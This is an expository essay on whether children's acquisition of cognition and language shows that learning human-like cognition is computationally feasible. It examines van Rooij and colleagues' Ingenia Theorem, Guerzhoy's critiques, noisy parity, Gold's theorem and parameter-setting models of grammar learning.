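# Human learners as evidence that cognition can be learned in feasible time

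## The argument from human learners and the terms it uses

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing it takes to acquire a skill from examples. Some of its results are hardness proofs, which show that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve certain learning problems in a practical amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) used one such proof to argue that no feasible procedure can learn human-like cognition from samples of human behaviour. They concluded that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a decoy at best. The obvious objection is that children acquire human cognition within a few years. A newborn speaks no language, but a few years later the same child can talk, plan and work out why a friend is cross. On this argument,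 the learning problem must be feasible if a few years of experience are enough to solve it, or if evolution could produce a brain for which they are enough.

That retort is the existence argument: humans acquire cognition, so acquiring cognition is a feasible learning problem. People usually make it in a sentence. The anthropologist Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, joked that machines that think like humans must be possible because they have been "overrunning the landscape" for millennia. An evolutionary version appears in If Anyone Builds It's *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page that accompanies a book about superhuman AI. The page argues that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so engineers may not need to understand it either.

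Neither remark addresses the dispute, which is about resources. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that some program behaves like a human, but they deny that anybody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time. An answer to them has to be an argument about resources, and it needs more premises than the joke does.

### The premises, and where the replies land

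1. Humans have the cognition in question.
2. They acquired it by learning, or by evolution and then learning.
3. Evolution and learning are physical processes, and a computer could in principle carry out the same steps at a comparable cost.
4. Both processes ran on bounded resources: a few years of experience for each child and, before that, a finite number of organisms and generations.
5. So acquiring cognition is tractable (roughly, its cost stays manageable as the problem grows) for the data that the world actually supplies.

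Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but a few people dispute premise 3. The physicist Roger Penrose, as Guerzhoy (2026) reads him in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks that human cognition may be computational, but in a sense that no ordinary computer can match. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot reject premise 3 on these grounds, because they have already granted that cognition is computation.

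Most of the dispute concerns premises 2 and 4. People who think that much of the mind is innate reject the claim that humans *learned* their cognition. If a child is born with most of what matters, the speed of childhood learning is poor evidence about learning from scratch. Tooby himself follows his joke with the "tricks, hacks, and heuristics" that evolution packed into the human brain. A defender of the existence argument can accept all this and count evolution as part of the learning, but must then also count the resources evolution used, which opens premise 4 to attack. Natural selection had an enormous number of organisms to work with. Its search may have taken far more resources than anyone could supply again, or it may have been lucky.

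Another reply disputes the relevance of the four premises, not their truth. Children may well solve a feasible problem, but it is a different problem from the one in the hardness proof. Both defenders and critics of the proof use this reply. van Rooij and colleagues distinguish running a mind from finding one, so their result holds even if every computation in a human head is tractable. Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that their proof covers arbitrary data, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. Recorded chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. He argues that a learner whose built-in biases suit that structure might do well where a blind search would fail.

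Finally, some people accept the conclusion for humans but refuse to extend it to machines. They point out that children explore, ask questions, have teachers and grow up in a culture, while a program that trains on a fixed file of recordings has none of this. They dispute a premise that the one-line versions of the argument leave out, that whatever is feasible for a child is feasible for a machine.

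### Tractable problems and hard ones

Van Rooij and colleagues follow complexity theorists in calling a problem tractable when some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below n^c, for some fixed power c, as the input size n grows. At n = 10, a method that takes n³ steps needs 1,000 steps and one that takes 2^n steps needs 1,024. At n = 100, the first needs a million steps and the second about 10^30.

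The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability (SAT), the task of finding out whether some assignment of values makes a formula in n true-or-false variables true. A proposed assignment is quick to check, but finding one that works may require trying all 2^n. SAT is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve all those checkable problems in polynomial time, which is what "P = NP" means. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP and hence that no such method exists. This was still unproved in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on talk of unpublished AI breakthroughs. As Guerzhoy points out, arguments that human-level language is intractable or unlearnable rely, often implicitly,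 on P ≠ NP or a closely related assumption.

An algorithm's growth rate is a loose guide to how practical it is. Theorists long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that the worst cases of SAT take exponential time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The method doesn't help anyone solve a formula in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The disproof also doesn't establish that P = NP, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*.

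So a method can have an acceptable growth rate and still be useless at every size that will ever occur. The reverse also happens, and it matters more here. In a LessWrong discussion, *computation complexity of agi design*, a commenter observed that a problem can be NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check) and still easy for all but extremely large cases. The original poster agreed that general intelligence might have exponential complexity while the human level remains within reach. This leaves a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, because humans succeed at only one size, and one size is not enough to infer a growth rate. So the fact that humans learned on bounded resources does not show that the problem is tractable in the theorists' sense. This may not matter much to the argument's defender, since an engineer who wants a human-level system needs learning to be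 feasible at human size, not at a million times that size.

NP-hardness is also a property of a whole family of problem instances. If P ≠ NP, it means that no fast method solves every instance, but any particular instance may be easy or hard. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, which is NP-hard in general. Some SAT formulas are 2-SAT formulas, in which every clause has just two parts, and fast methods solve all of these. Showing that a given formula is hard therefore requires examining the formula itself.

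Strictly speaking, a single instance cannot be intractable, since nothing about it grows and some short program prints its answer. So anyone who calls human cognition intractable to learn has to say what the growing quantity, n, is. For van Rooij and colleagues, n is the length of the description of a situation. They hold that learning may succeed for trivially simple situations but will need astronomical resources as situations approach real-life complexity.

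*10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of humans, because its results mainly concern the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general methods. The complaint about generality is fair, but the one about determinism doesn't apply to the proof of van Rooij and colleagues, which also covers methods that use chance and requires only that they sometimes produce a program slightly better than guessing.

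### Parity, and the difference between data and computing

That proof concerns random-example learning, in which the learner receives cases at random, each with the right answer attached. The learner cannot pick the cases, has no teacher, and receives the cases in no useful order. It chooses from a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class, that is defined before any data arrive.

A good toy example is the parity function. Take strings of four bits and a hidden subset of the four positions. The label of a string is 1 if the hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number. With four positions there are 2^4 = 16 possible subsets, and so 16 hypotheses. Let s1 be 1 if position 1 belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not, and likewise for s2, s3 and s4. Every example is then an equation, in a kind of arithmetic that keeps track only of odd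 and even (so 1 + 1 = 0):

| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s1 + s2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s2 + s3 = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | s3 + s4 = 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | s2 + s3 + s4 = 0 |

Adding the last two equations leaves s2 = 0. The top equation then gives s1 = 1, the next one gives s3 = 1, and s3 + s4 = 0 gives s4 = 1. The hidden subset is positions 1, 3 and 4. Each example has halved the number of remaining hypotheses, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

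This scales well. For a string of n bits, slightly more than n random examples almost always determine the subset, and the learner finds it by Gaussian elimination, which cancels unknowns one at a time. Solving m equations in d unknowns this way takes on the order of md² steps, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For 100 bits, that is about a million steps, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

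In the noisy version of the problem, as *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines it, each equation is true only with some probability between one half and one, and the learner cannot tell which ones are false. Wrong labels make elimination fail. If only the third label in the table is flipped, the same steps lead to positions 2 and 4, with no sign of an error. The learner also can't reach the answer by gradually improving a rough guess, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so even a guess with 99 of 100 positions right does no better than chance.

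With 100 bits, a few hundred examples are enough to identify the true subset even if a tenth of the labels are wrong, because the true subset will agree with about 90 per cent of the labels and each wrong subset with about half. But the learner has to find the true subset among 2^100 candidates, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion candidates a second.

Cleverer methods are still slow. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives the best known running time at ordinary noise levels as about 2^(n/log n). It also reports that the problem is widely believed to stay hard even when the share of wrong labels is as small as 1/√n, which is one in a hundred for strings of 10,000 bits. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still used the working assumption that no polynomial-time method exists. This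 assumption is a separate conjecture that nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

Learning theorists distinguish sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, from the amount of computing it needs. Noisy parity can be learned from few examples but, as far as anyone knows, only with a prohibitive amount of computing. The distinction is clearest in a variant where only k of the n positions matter. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the conjecture that, even with unlimited examples, a learner for this variant needs time that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k.

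The variant also shows how much a learner can gain from a prior, or inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses before it has seen any data. A learner that knows exactly ten of 100 positions matter has about 17 trillion subsets to consider, down from 10^30. If it also knows that the ten lie among the first twenty positions, fewer than 200,000 subsets remain, and the noisy problem becomes trivial. The data are the same in every case. Such prior knowledge has to come from somewhere, and when the learner is a child, the suspected source is evolution.

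Guerzhoy's taxonomy has separate entries for the claim that human-level language is intractable to compute and the claim that it is unlearnable from feasible amounts of data. He files the argument of van Rooij and colleagues under learnability, although their problem is hard because the learner has to search for a suitable program. The program can have at most K bits, so there are fewer than 2^(K+1) candidates. In the simplest case, with one human-like response to each situation, a learner with unlimited computation would need only a number of examples roughly proportional to K to pick out a program that predicts well.

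The same distinction applies to the evidence from children. Counts of the words a child hears are evidence about sample complexity. A low count would show that a learner with a child's endowment can manage on little data. Word counts can't tell us how much computing the child's brain does, or how much went into producing that brain.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

The cost of producing the brain is the subject of an argument in Guerzhoy's 2026 paper, which he wrote for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. He starts from two suppositions. Earth is a physical system that, by physical processes, produced organisms with human-level language. And producing such organisms is a computationally intractable problem, assuming that P ≠ NP. If both hold, he argues, one of two things must be the case:

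- P = NP; or
- the emergence of language-using organisms was an exponentially unlikely event that happened on Earth all the same, perhaps with a selection effect behind it, since only where it happened is there anyone to discuss it.

Someone can hold physicalism, intractability and P ≠ NP together by accepting that an exponentially unlikely event occurred, and Guerzhoy does not claim otherwise. But he cites a 2019 poll in remarking that doubt about P ≠ NP is only somewhat uncommon among theorists, and he finds this unpopular position clearly preferable to accepting such an unlikely event. He objects to sceptics about language models who are physicalists and assume P ≠ NP without comment, because he thinks the assumption may beg the question in this context.

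Anyone who dislikes both options can instead deny the supposition that led to them, that making language users is intractable. This is the evolutionary form of the existence argument again, but it now makes explicit that anyone who rejects the argument must accept one of the two options.

"Exponentially" is a little too strong, though. If a natural process of polynomial length yields language users with probability 1/n^d, for some fixed d, then repeating it a small multiple of n^d times would very probably yield them, and the total time would still be polynomial. Intractability therefore requires a probability that falls below 1/n^d for every fixed d once n is large enough, but the probability need not be as small as 1/2^n. Since the October 2026 result on SAT, nobody can assume that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time.

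## Whether a child solves the problem that the hardness proofs describe

Guerzhoy starts the dilemma by supposing that producing language users is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues offer their theorem as proof of a closely related claim, that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by learning from human behaviour. They call the problem behind the theorem AI-by-Learning. A child's success counts against the theorem only if children solve that problem by growing up.

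### What the engineer has to find

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program and can collect samples of human behaviour at will. Each sample is a pair. It consists of a situation s, written as a string of n bits, and a behaviour b that a human showed in that situation, written as a string of m bits. The pairs come from a distribution D, which may describe one person or a finite group. The engineer also has a number K, the amount of storage available for the finished program. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, such that for a random situation s from D

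Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a human might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program responds in a human-like way. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess does. For example, if there are eight possible behaviours and humans might show two of them, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. The program has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With a margin of 1/n² and situations of 1,000 bits, one extra success in a million attempts is enough. The engineer's method needs to produce such a program only with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

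According to the Ingenia Theorem, this problem is intractable. The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives random strings with one-bit labels. The solver is promised that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. The puzzle's hardness follows from a result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). A solver with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method many times with K = k, and test each resulting program on fresh samples. If the best program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist, and if none did, the other case would hold. This would solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly, so on the standard assumptions no such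 method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues stress how much their assumptions favor the engineer. The data contain no errors and no sampling bias, the engineer may use any present or future method, and an adequate program definitely exists. They call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because real engineers have none of these guarantees.

### The child beside the engineer

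To solve AI-by-Learning in the theorem's sense, an engineer's method must work for every distribution that a fast program can generate, including strings and labels that no human produced. In one of Guerzhoy's examples, a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling rule that is impractical to reverse) computes each behaviour from the situation. No child grows up among people who behave like that. In the noisy parity problem, a toddler who heard a few hundred strings of 100 bits, each with its unreliable label, would not work out the hidden subset, and neither would an adult. So children cope with the world they are born into, but they do not solve the whole family of problems that the theorem covers.

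A child also isn't trying to imitate a population. She becomes one more person, with her own habits and opinions, and her behaviour becomes part of the human record. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the formula requires only that each response be one that a human in the group might give. The program needn't match how often people give it. An ordinary adult would pass that test, but partly because the adult has a human brain, which doesn't help an engineer. Slips of the tongue, optical illusions and boredom on long car journeys all count as human-like, and a child's brain produces them without her having to learn them. An engineer with a different sort of machine has to recover them from the samples. The same score would therefore be a more impressive feat of learning for a machine.

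A child also isn't given labelled pairs of situations and behaviours. She sees her brother slam a door, but she can't see the memory or the hunger that was part of his situation, and nobody marks where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues note that real engineers face both difficulties, but they spare Dr. Ingenia from them. The child has worse data than Dr. Ingenia in this respect, but she has the advantage of being able to do something and watch what happens.

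Some of these differences make the engineer's task easier than the child's and others make it harder, which is a problem for the claim to have found a lower bound. Guerzhoy points out that the authors made the engineer's task easier in some ways without showing that they had not made it harder in others. Demanding success on every distribution that a fast program can generate makes the task much harder, and clean data do not obviously compensate for that. The theorem therefore does not establish a minimum difficulty for learning from human beings, whether the learner is a machine or a child.

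A child's brain also has a fixed size and deals with situations of limited complexity, whereas the theorem describes how the required computation grows as n increases without limit. It doesn't give the amount of computation needed for any particular n. When van Rooij and colleagues say that real-life complexity puts the problem out of reach, they need a separate argument that n is large enough in real life to make the problem infeasible.

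### The limit on the program's size

The hardness of Hirahara's cases depends on the number K. All the labels in these cases are correct, and the perfect program, if there is one, computes a parity-like rule. Gaussian elimination can learn parity from error-free labels, and Hirahara remarks that it easily finds a rule that fits the data here too. But many different rules fit, and the NP-hard part is deciding whether any of them has a short enough program.

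In his construction, each label is a secret bit that a mathematical scheme has split into shares, and each share is encrypted in the string with its own random key. A program that stores enough of the right keys can decrypt enough shares to recover the bit, but with too few keys it gets no information about the bit. Finding the smallest number of keys that suffices is a known NP-hard problem, and the number of keys determines the length of the program.

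A parity rule over n positions takes roughly n bits to write down, one for each position. An engineer whose K was comfortably larger than n could therefore solve every one of these cases by elimination. They are hard only if the engineer's whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation it responds to. That is a strange restriction to place on a mind, since a person remembers thousands of situations and a child's brain need not be the smallest device that would do the job.

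Learning can still be hard for a learner with enough storage. Hirahara notes that, on cryptographic assumptions, some efficiently computable rules remain unlearnable even when the learner may use any program that runs fast. Theorists believe the same of noisy parity. But nobody has proved NP-hardness for learners without a tight size limit, and earlier work that Hirahara reviews shows that one common type of proof cannot establish it unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So the theorem covers large values of K only in the sense that K is part of the input, and the hardness comes from cases in which K is small.

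### Guerzhoy's critique and the low bar

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, according to his later workshop paper. The same journal had published the theorem. He mainly observes that nothing in the proof is specific to humans. Every step remains valid if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label ImageNet, but neural networks have done so since 2012.

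Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task with a fixed set of inputs, and that their theorem concerns situations of growing complexity. This answer doesn't address Guerzhoy's simpler example, in which a learner has to separate images whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The task stays easy however many pixels the images have, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable too. The mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because the family it belongs to is hard, which Guerzhoy compares to concluding that 2-SAT is intractable because SAT is. He claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable.

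The formula supports him. Suppose that the situations are typed questions and the behaviours are strings of a few dozen characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so random guessing scores close to zero. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" does far better, because people say that in reply to all sorts of questions. Its response is human-like much of the time, which easily clears the bar. The program needs no samples, and longer questions are no harder for it. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low to make their theorem stronger, which works for arbitrary distributions but makes the problem trivial for the human distribution. One line of code can meet a standard that, they write, existing AI systems fail to meet.

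A defender could demand good performance across every kind of situation that people handle. A child would then be a much more interesting example, because meeting that standard takes something like real competence. But the proof would still apply only through distributions that have no known connection with people, as it did with the lower standard, so Guerzhoy's request for a precise definition of "human-like" is substantive.

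Hard cases might enter the human distribution through algorithms that people carry out with pen and paper, including algorithms that scramble their input. If people can carry out any algorithm, then some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything in the proof. Guerzhoy doubts that people do run arbitrary algorithms, and he adds that much depends on what the data contain. Learning may be easy if the samples include the written working, and impossible for uninteresting reasons if they leave it out. He gives the example of somebody who encrypts messages with a secret pad of random numbers. No learner can predict the output without the pad, but other humans can't either, and this isn't considered a defect in their cognition.

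Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to any of this. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by van Rooij and Guest, warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as substitutes for human participants. It relies on the 2024 theorem and does not address the objection about distributions. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij states the conclusion more strongly than before: "AI systems can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The claim in the 2024 paper was about the next few decades. The theorem supports neither version, because it concerns growth rates and does not attach a number of years to any particular size.

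### If the child solves it, and if not

Suppose first that a child does solve AI-by-Learning, at least for the distribution of human behaviour. Then a physical process has used bounded resources to find a human-like program. The theorem still holds for arbitrary distributions, but it does not apply to cognition, because human behaviour is a distribution that a learner can manage.

The comparison with the engineer makes it more likely that children acquire cognition without solving AI-by-Learning. If so, the difficulty of that problem is no obstacle to people. The theorem leaves open whether a machine could also acquire cognition as a child does, or in some other way. If it could, the difficulty may be no obstacle to the machine either.

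One of van Rooij and colleagues' two replies to this is their distinction between running a mind and finding one. It works well for an adult mind but less well for a child's, because some or all of the search is still going on in childhood. They list learning, along with language and planning, among the human capacities that cognitive science has to explain. If every human cognitive computation is tractable, as they allow, then children's learning is tractable too and cannot amount to solving an intractable problem. They could reply that a newborn's brain already contains most of what the search had to find, which would mean that evolution did most of the searching.

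They also argue that the theorem holds for any method. This is correct if the method starts from samples and has to succeed on every distribution. If an engineer simulated a newborn's brain in full detail and raised it among people, the simulation might become a competent adult and still be useless at hash functions and noisy parity. The method would then have failed by the theorem's standard. The theorem establishes that every fast method fails on some distribution, but this method need not fail on human behaviour.

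Van Rooij and colleagues also make a more modest argument against people who call human-level AI inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed should be able to produce a feasible procedure and prove that it works. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who claims certainty, but the argument doesn't apply to someone who only thinks, on the evidence of children, that the search could succeed.

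### A learner with the answer built in

The existence argument has a weakness here, because a single success cannot refute a claim about a family of problems. Suppose the builder of a learner for noisy parity on 100 bits knows the hidden subset and stores it in the machine, which takes 100 bits. The learner then labels every string correctly without seeing any examples or doing any search. This does not show that noisy parity is easy, because the learner succeeds on only one of the 2^100 possible subsets and does no better than a coin toss on any other.

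*The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a related result as a game. One player chooses a hidden subset, and the other chooses a learning algorithm without knowing it. The chance that the learner ends up more than 51 per cent accurate is exponentially small in n. The result is about gradient-based learners, which improve by many small corrections, and unlike the Ingenia Theorem it does not depend on P ≠ NP. If the second player can see the subset before choosing the algorithm, that player always wins. Human brains took shape in the world where children now have to use them, so a child is like a learner chosen in this second version of the game.

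A newborn does not have the whole answer, since a baby who learns Yoruba in Lagos would have learned Japanese in Osaka. A builder can give the parity learner similar flexibility by telling it only that the hidden subset consists of ten of the first twenty positions. A hundred examples, a tenth of them wrong, will then nearly always be enough to identify the subset, and a laptop can check every remaining candidate in seconds. This learner would still fail on almost every subset of the 100 positions, but an observer would have to try subsets outside the range to discover that, and might otherwise take it for a general learner. All the children anyone has observed grew up in human surroundings, so no one has seen how they would do on the equivalent test.

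*10 quick takes about AGI* objects to arguments from complexity theory on the grounds that particular, fixed instances of a hard problem may be solvable by other means. People may be able to exploit a regularity, accept an approximation, or avoid the problem altogether. This finite-instance objection is sound, and it is why the Ingenia Theorem cannot show that human cognition is out of reach. For the same reason, a child's learning cannot show that the theorem is false, because a family of problems can be hard even when the one member that matters is easy, or is easy for a learner that starts with the right assumptions.

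That possibility also adds a third option to Guerzhoy's dilemma, one that comes from his own objection to van Rooij and colleagues. He argues that if producing language users is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But a problem is intractable as a family of instances, and Earth is only one instance. If the family consists of all the planets and environments in which language users might have to emerge, Earth could be an easy member of a hard family, much as a 2-SAT formula is an easy instance of SAT. P could then differ from NP without anything improbable having happened.

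This position is of little use to the sceptics he is arguing with. Anyone who takes it has admitted that the case was easy enough for an unguided physical process, and must find a different reason to think that engineers will fail. A sceptic could instead insist that Earth's case was hard, meaning that any process that began without the answer would need enormous resources to reach it. That would mean either that Earth was very lucky or that natural selection used those resources. Neither possibility bears on whether P = NP, because one success at one size cannot settle that question.

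## Proofs that language cannot be learned from examples, and the fact that children learn it

Linguists faced this conflict between proof and observation long before van Rooij and colleagues published their theorem. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify the right language from examples alone if the range of possible languages is too wide. Yet children hear examples, get few useful corrections, and learn whatever language surrounds them. Many linguists accepted Gold's proof and concluded from this success that children must start with some knowledge of what human languages are like.

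### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences, and a learner as anything that turns the sentences heard so far into a guess about the language. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the proof. The learner hears an endless stream of sentences from one language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence appears at least once. It is never told that a string is not a sentence. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the sentences.

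Suppose that the only word is "ha". The language L1 contains just "ha", L2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and in general Ln contains every laugh of up to n syllables. One more language, L∞, contains all laughs of any finite length. No learner can learn this whole collection, because the following procedure defeats every candidate:

1. Repeat "ha" until the learner guesses L1. If it never does, go on for ever, and it has failed on L1.
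2. Once it guesses L1, add "ha ha" and repeat both laughs until it guesses L2. If it never does, it has failed on L2.
3. Continue in the same way with L3, L4 and so on.

A learner that passes every stage has heard every possible laugh, so its stream was a valid sample of L∞. But it changed its guess infinitely often, so it failed to learn L∞. A learner that guesses L∞ early and never changes its guess also fails, because the stream then keeps repeating the same short laughs, and the right answer is one of the finite languages.

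A learner that guesses exactly the set of sentences it has heard will identify any finite language. But adding a single infinite language to the collection of all finite ones makes the collection unlearnable. The standard families of formal grammars generate all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so these families are unlearnable in Gold's sense.

The proof puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing power, so it concerns data alone. Noisy parity is the opposite case, since a few hundred examples contain the answer but extracting it is hard. Johnson points out that the proof is general enough to cover learners who prefer simple rules or notice when a sentence they expected never comes, which critics had suggested as ways children escape it. Complicated grammar is not the source of the difficulty either, because a learner that always guesses one particular language trivially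 learns that language, however intricate it is.

The argument for innate knowledge combines Gold's theorem with the premise that children learn their languages without being able to rely on corrections. By the theorem, this would be impossible if nothing restricted the languages they consider. Proponents conclude that something does restrict those languages, and that it must be innate.

Johnson objects that the argument shifts between two meanings of "learnable". In ordinary use, it means that nearly any child in nearly any normal surroundings learns roughly the right language by about age five. Gold's criterion is stricter in demanding exact success on every stream of sentences, however perverse, but laxer in setting no deadline. Adding a deadline would make nearly everything unlearnable. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires her language after about 4,280,000 sentences. If British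 and American English shared all the sentences she heard, no learner could tell which of the two to guess. He compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no difficulty for the calculators people use.

Guerzhoy makes the same kind of objection to the Ingenia Theorem, but about perverse distributions instead of perverse orders of presentation. The last step of the argument for innate knowledge also has a gap. Every learner succeeds on some range of languages, and the human range might follow from how people learn in general. Johnson notes that nothing in Gold's model represents innateness.

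### The poverty of the stimulus

In his best-known argument for innate grammar, which does not depend on Gold, Noam Chomsky starts from something speakers know and asks which sentences could have taught it to them. Pullum and Scholz (2002) reproduce his examples. "The dog in the corner is hungry" becomes the question "Is the dog in the corner hungry?" A child who hears such pairs might conclude that you form a question by moving the first auxiliary verb ("is", "can", "will") to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for longer sentences such as "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". The main-clause rule gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?"

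Experiments by Crain and Nakayama in 1987 confirmed that children learn the main-clause rule. According to Pullum and Scholz, Chomsky held that the sentences that would show this rule is the correct one are so rare that some people may never hear one. If so, children must favour rules about sentence structure over rules about word order before they hear the evidence. In learning theory, this preference is a prior, and it makes up for the missing data. More computing would not help a learner choose between two rules that both fit everything it has heard.

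Pullum and Scholz complain that claims of this sort usually come without any counts. They checked a similar argument about the word "one". In "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one", it can stand for "blue glass" as well as for "glass", and the linguist C. L. Baker thought a child would need very unusual circumstances to discover this. Pullum and Scholz found suitable examples in the first texts they opened. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Lady Bracknell cannot recall the General's Christian name but has no doubt that he had one. Here "one" stands for "Christian name" and not just "name", since she knows his surname. They found another example in a television soap opera. They concede that few toddlers watch Wilde's plays, but argue that examples so easy to find can't be as rare as Baker's argument requires.

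More examples would not fully solve the problem of learning to form questions. Pullum and Scholz mention Robert Freidin's point that hearing "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" shows only that this question is allowed. A child could still believe that any auxiliary may move to the front. To rule out "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", she needs a correction, a prior, or some way of learning from the fact that nobody says it.

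Chomsky's side replies that the critics have understated the child's task. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011) gives the example "Can eagles that fly eat?" This can only mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?", not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though the second question is also sensible. English speakers accept a silly meaning when the grammar allows no other, as in "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?", where somebody kept a losing hiker walking. So a child has to learn which meanings a string can have as well as which strings are grammatical. This is a strong objection to any model that only sorts strings into grammatical and ungrammatical, though it doesn't show that the missing knowledge is specific to language. Berwick and colleagues hope to reduce the language-specific part to a minimum.

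### A trap among eight grammars

One proposal is that this innate part consists of fixed principles and a limited number of parameters, which work like switches. One switch puts the object after the verb, as in English, or before it, as in Japanese. Learning a grammar then means setting the switches. There are only finitely many grammars, so Gold's proof no longer applies, and little information remains to be learned. With 40 two-way switches, 40 well-chosen yes-or-no facts would be enough to identify the grammar.

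The learner still has to find the right settings. Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, point out that 40 switches allow 2^40 grammars, about a trillion, which is far too many to try in turn. They analysed a learner that remembers only its current grammar and changes it only when it cannot parse a sentence. It then flips one switch at random and keeps the change only if the sentence now parses.

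They tried this learner on three switches, and so on eight grammars. The first switch puts the subject before or after the rest of the clause, and the second puts the object before or after the verb. The third, which linguists call V2, moves the verb into second place in main clauses, as German and Dutch do. Suppose that the learner currently has verb–object–subject order with V2 on (VOS+V2), and that everyone around it speaks English. V2 moves the verb and lets the subject come first, so "Hans bought the book" parses. "Yesterday Hans bought the book" does not:

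| Grammar | How it orders the sentence |
|---|---|
| English (SVO, V2 off) | Yesterday Hans bought the book |
| The learner's grammar (VOS+V2) | Yesterday bought the book Hans |
| After flipping the subject switch (SVO+V2) | Yesterday bought Hans the book |
| After flipping the object switch (OVS+V2) | Yesterday bought the book Hans |
| After flipping V2 (VOS) | Yesterday bought the book Hans |

None of the three flips makes the sentence parse, so the learner rejects them all. The same happens with the other English patterns it can't parse, all of which begin with an adverb. English is only two flips away, but the learner will never reach it. In such a local maximum, no single flip appears to help, much as a nearly correct guess in the parity problem does no better than a bad one. Gibson and Wexler found that six of the 56 possible pairs of starting grammar and target have this problem. Their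 preferred remedy was to keep V2 switched off until the child has had time to set the other two switches.

*Learning from Triggers* (Berwick and Niyogi, 1996) found 12 pairs of starting grammar and target grammar for which the learner can fail, up from the six that Gibson and Wexler had found. Gibson and Wexler had looked for starting points with no route to the target, but a learner that has a route may still take a different one into a trap. Berwick and Niyogi described the learner as a Markov chain, a system that moves among a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. The states are the eight grammars. The chance of moving from one grammar to a neighbouring one is one third (the chance of picking the right switch) times the share of the target's sentences that the neighbour can parse and the current grammar cannot.

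For example, let a learner begin with object–verb–subject order and V2 off, and let it hear the 12 English sentence patterns equally often. Two of them can move it to subject–object–verb order, from which it always reaches English in the end. Three can move it to OVS+V2, from which it can only go on to the trap in the table. By the transition rule it therefore ends in the trap three times out of five. (The article gives the figure as two in five, which does not match its own rule and Gibson and Wexler's sentence lists.)

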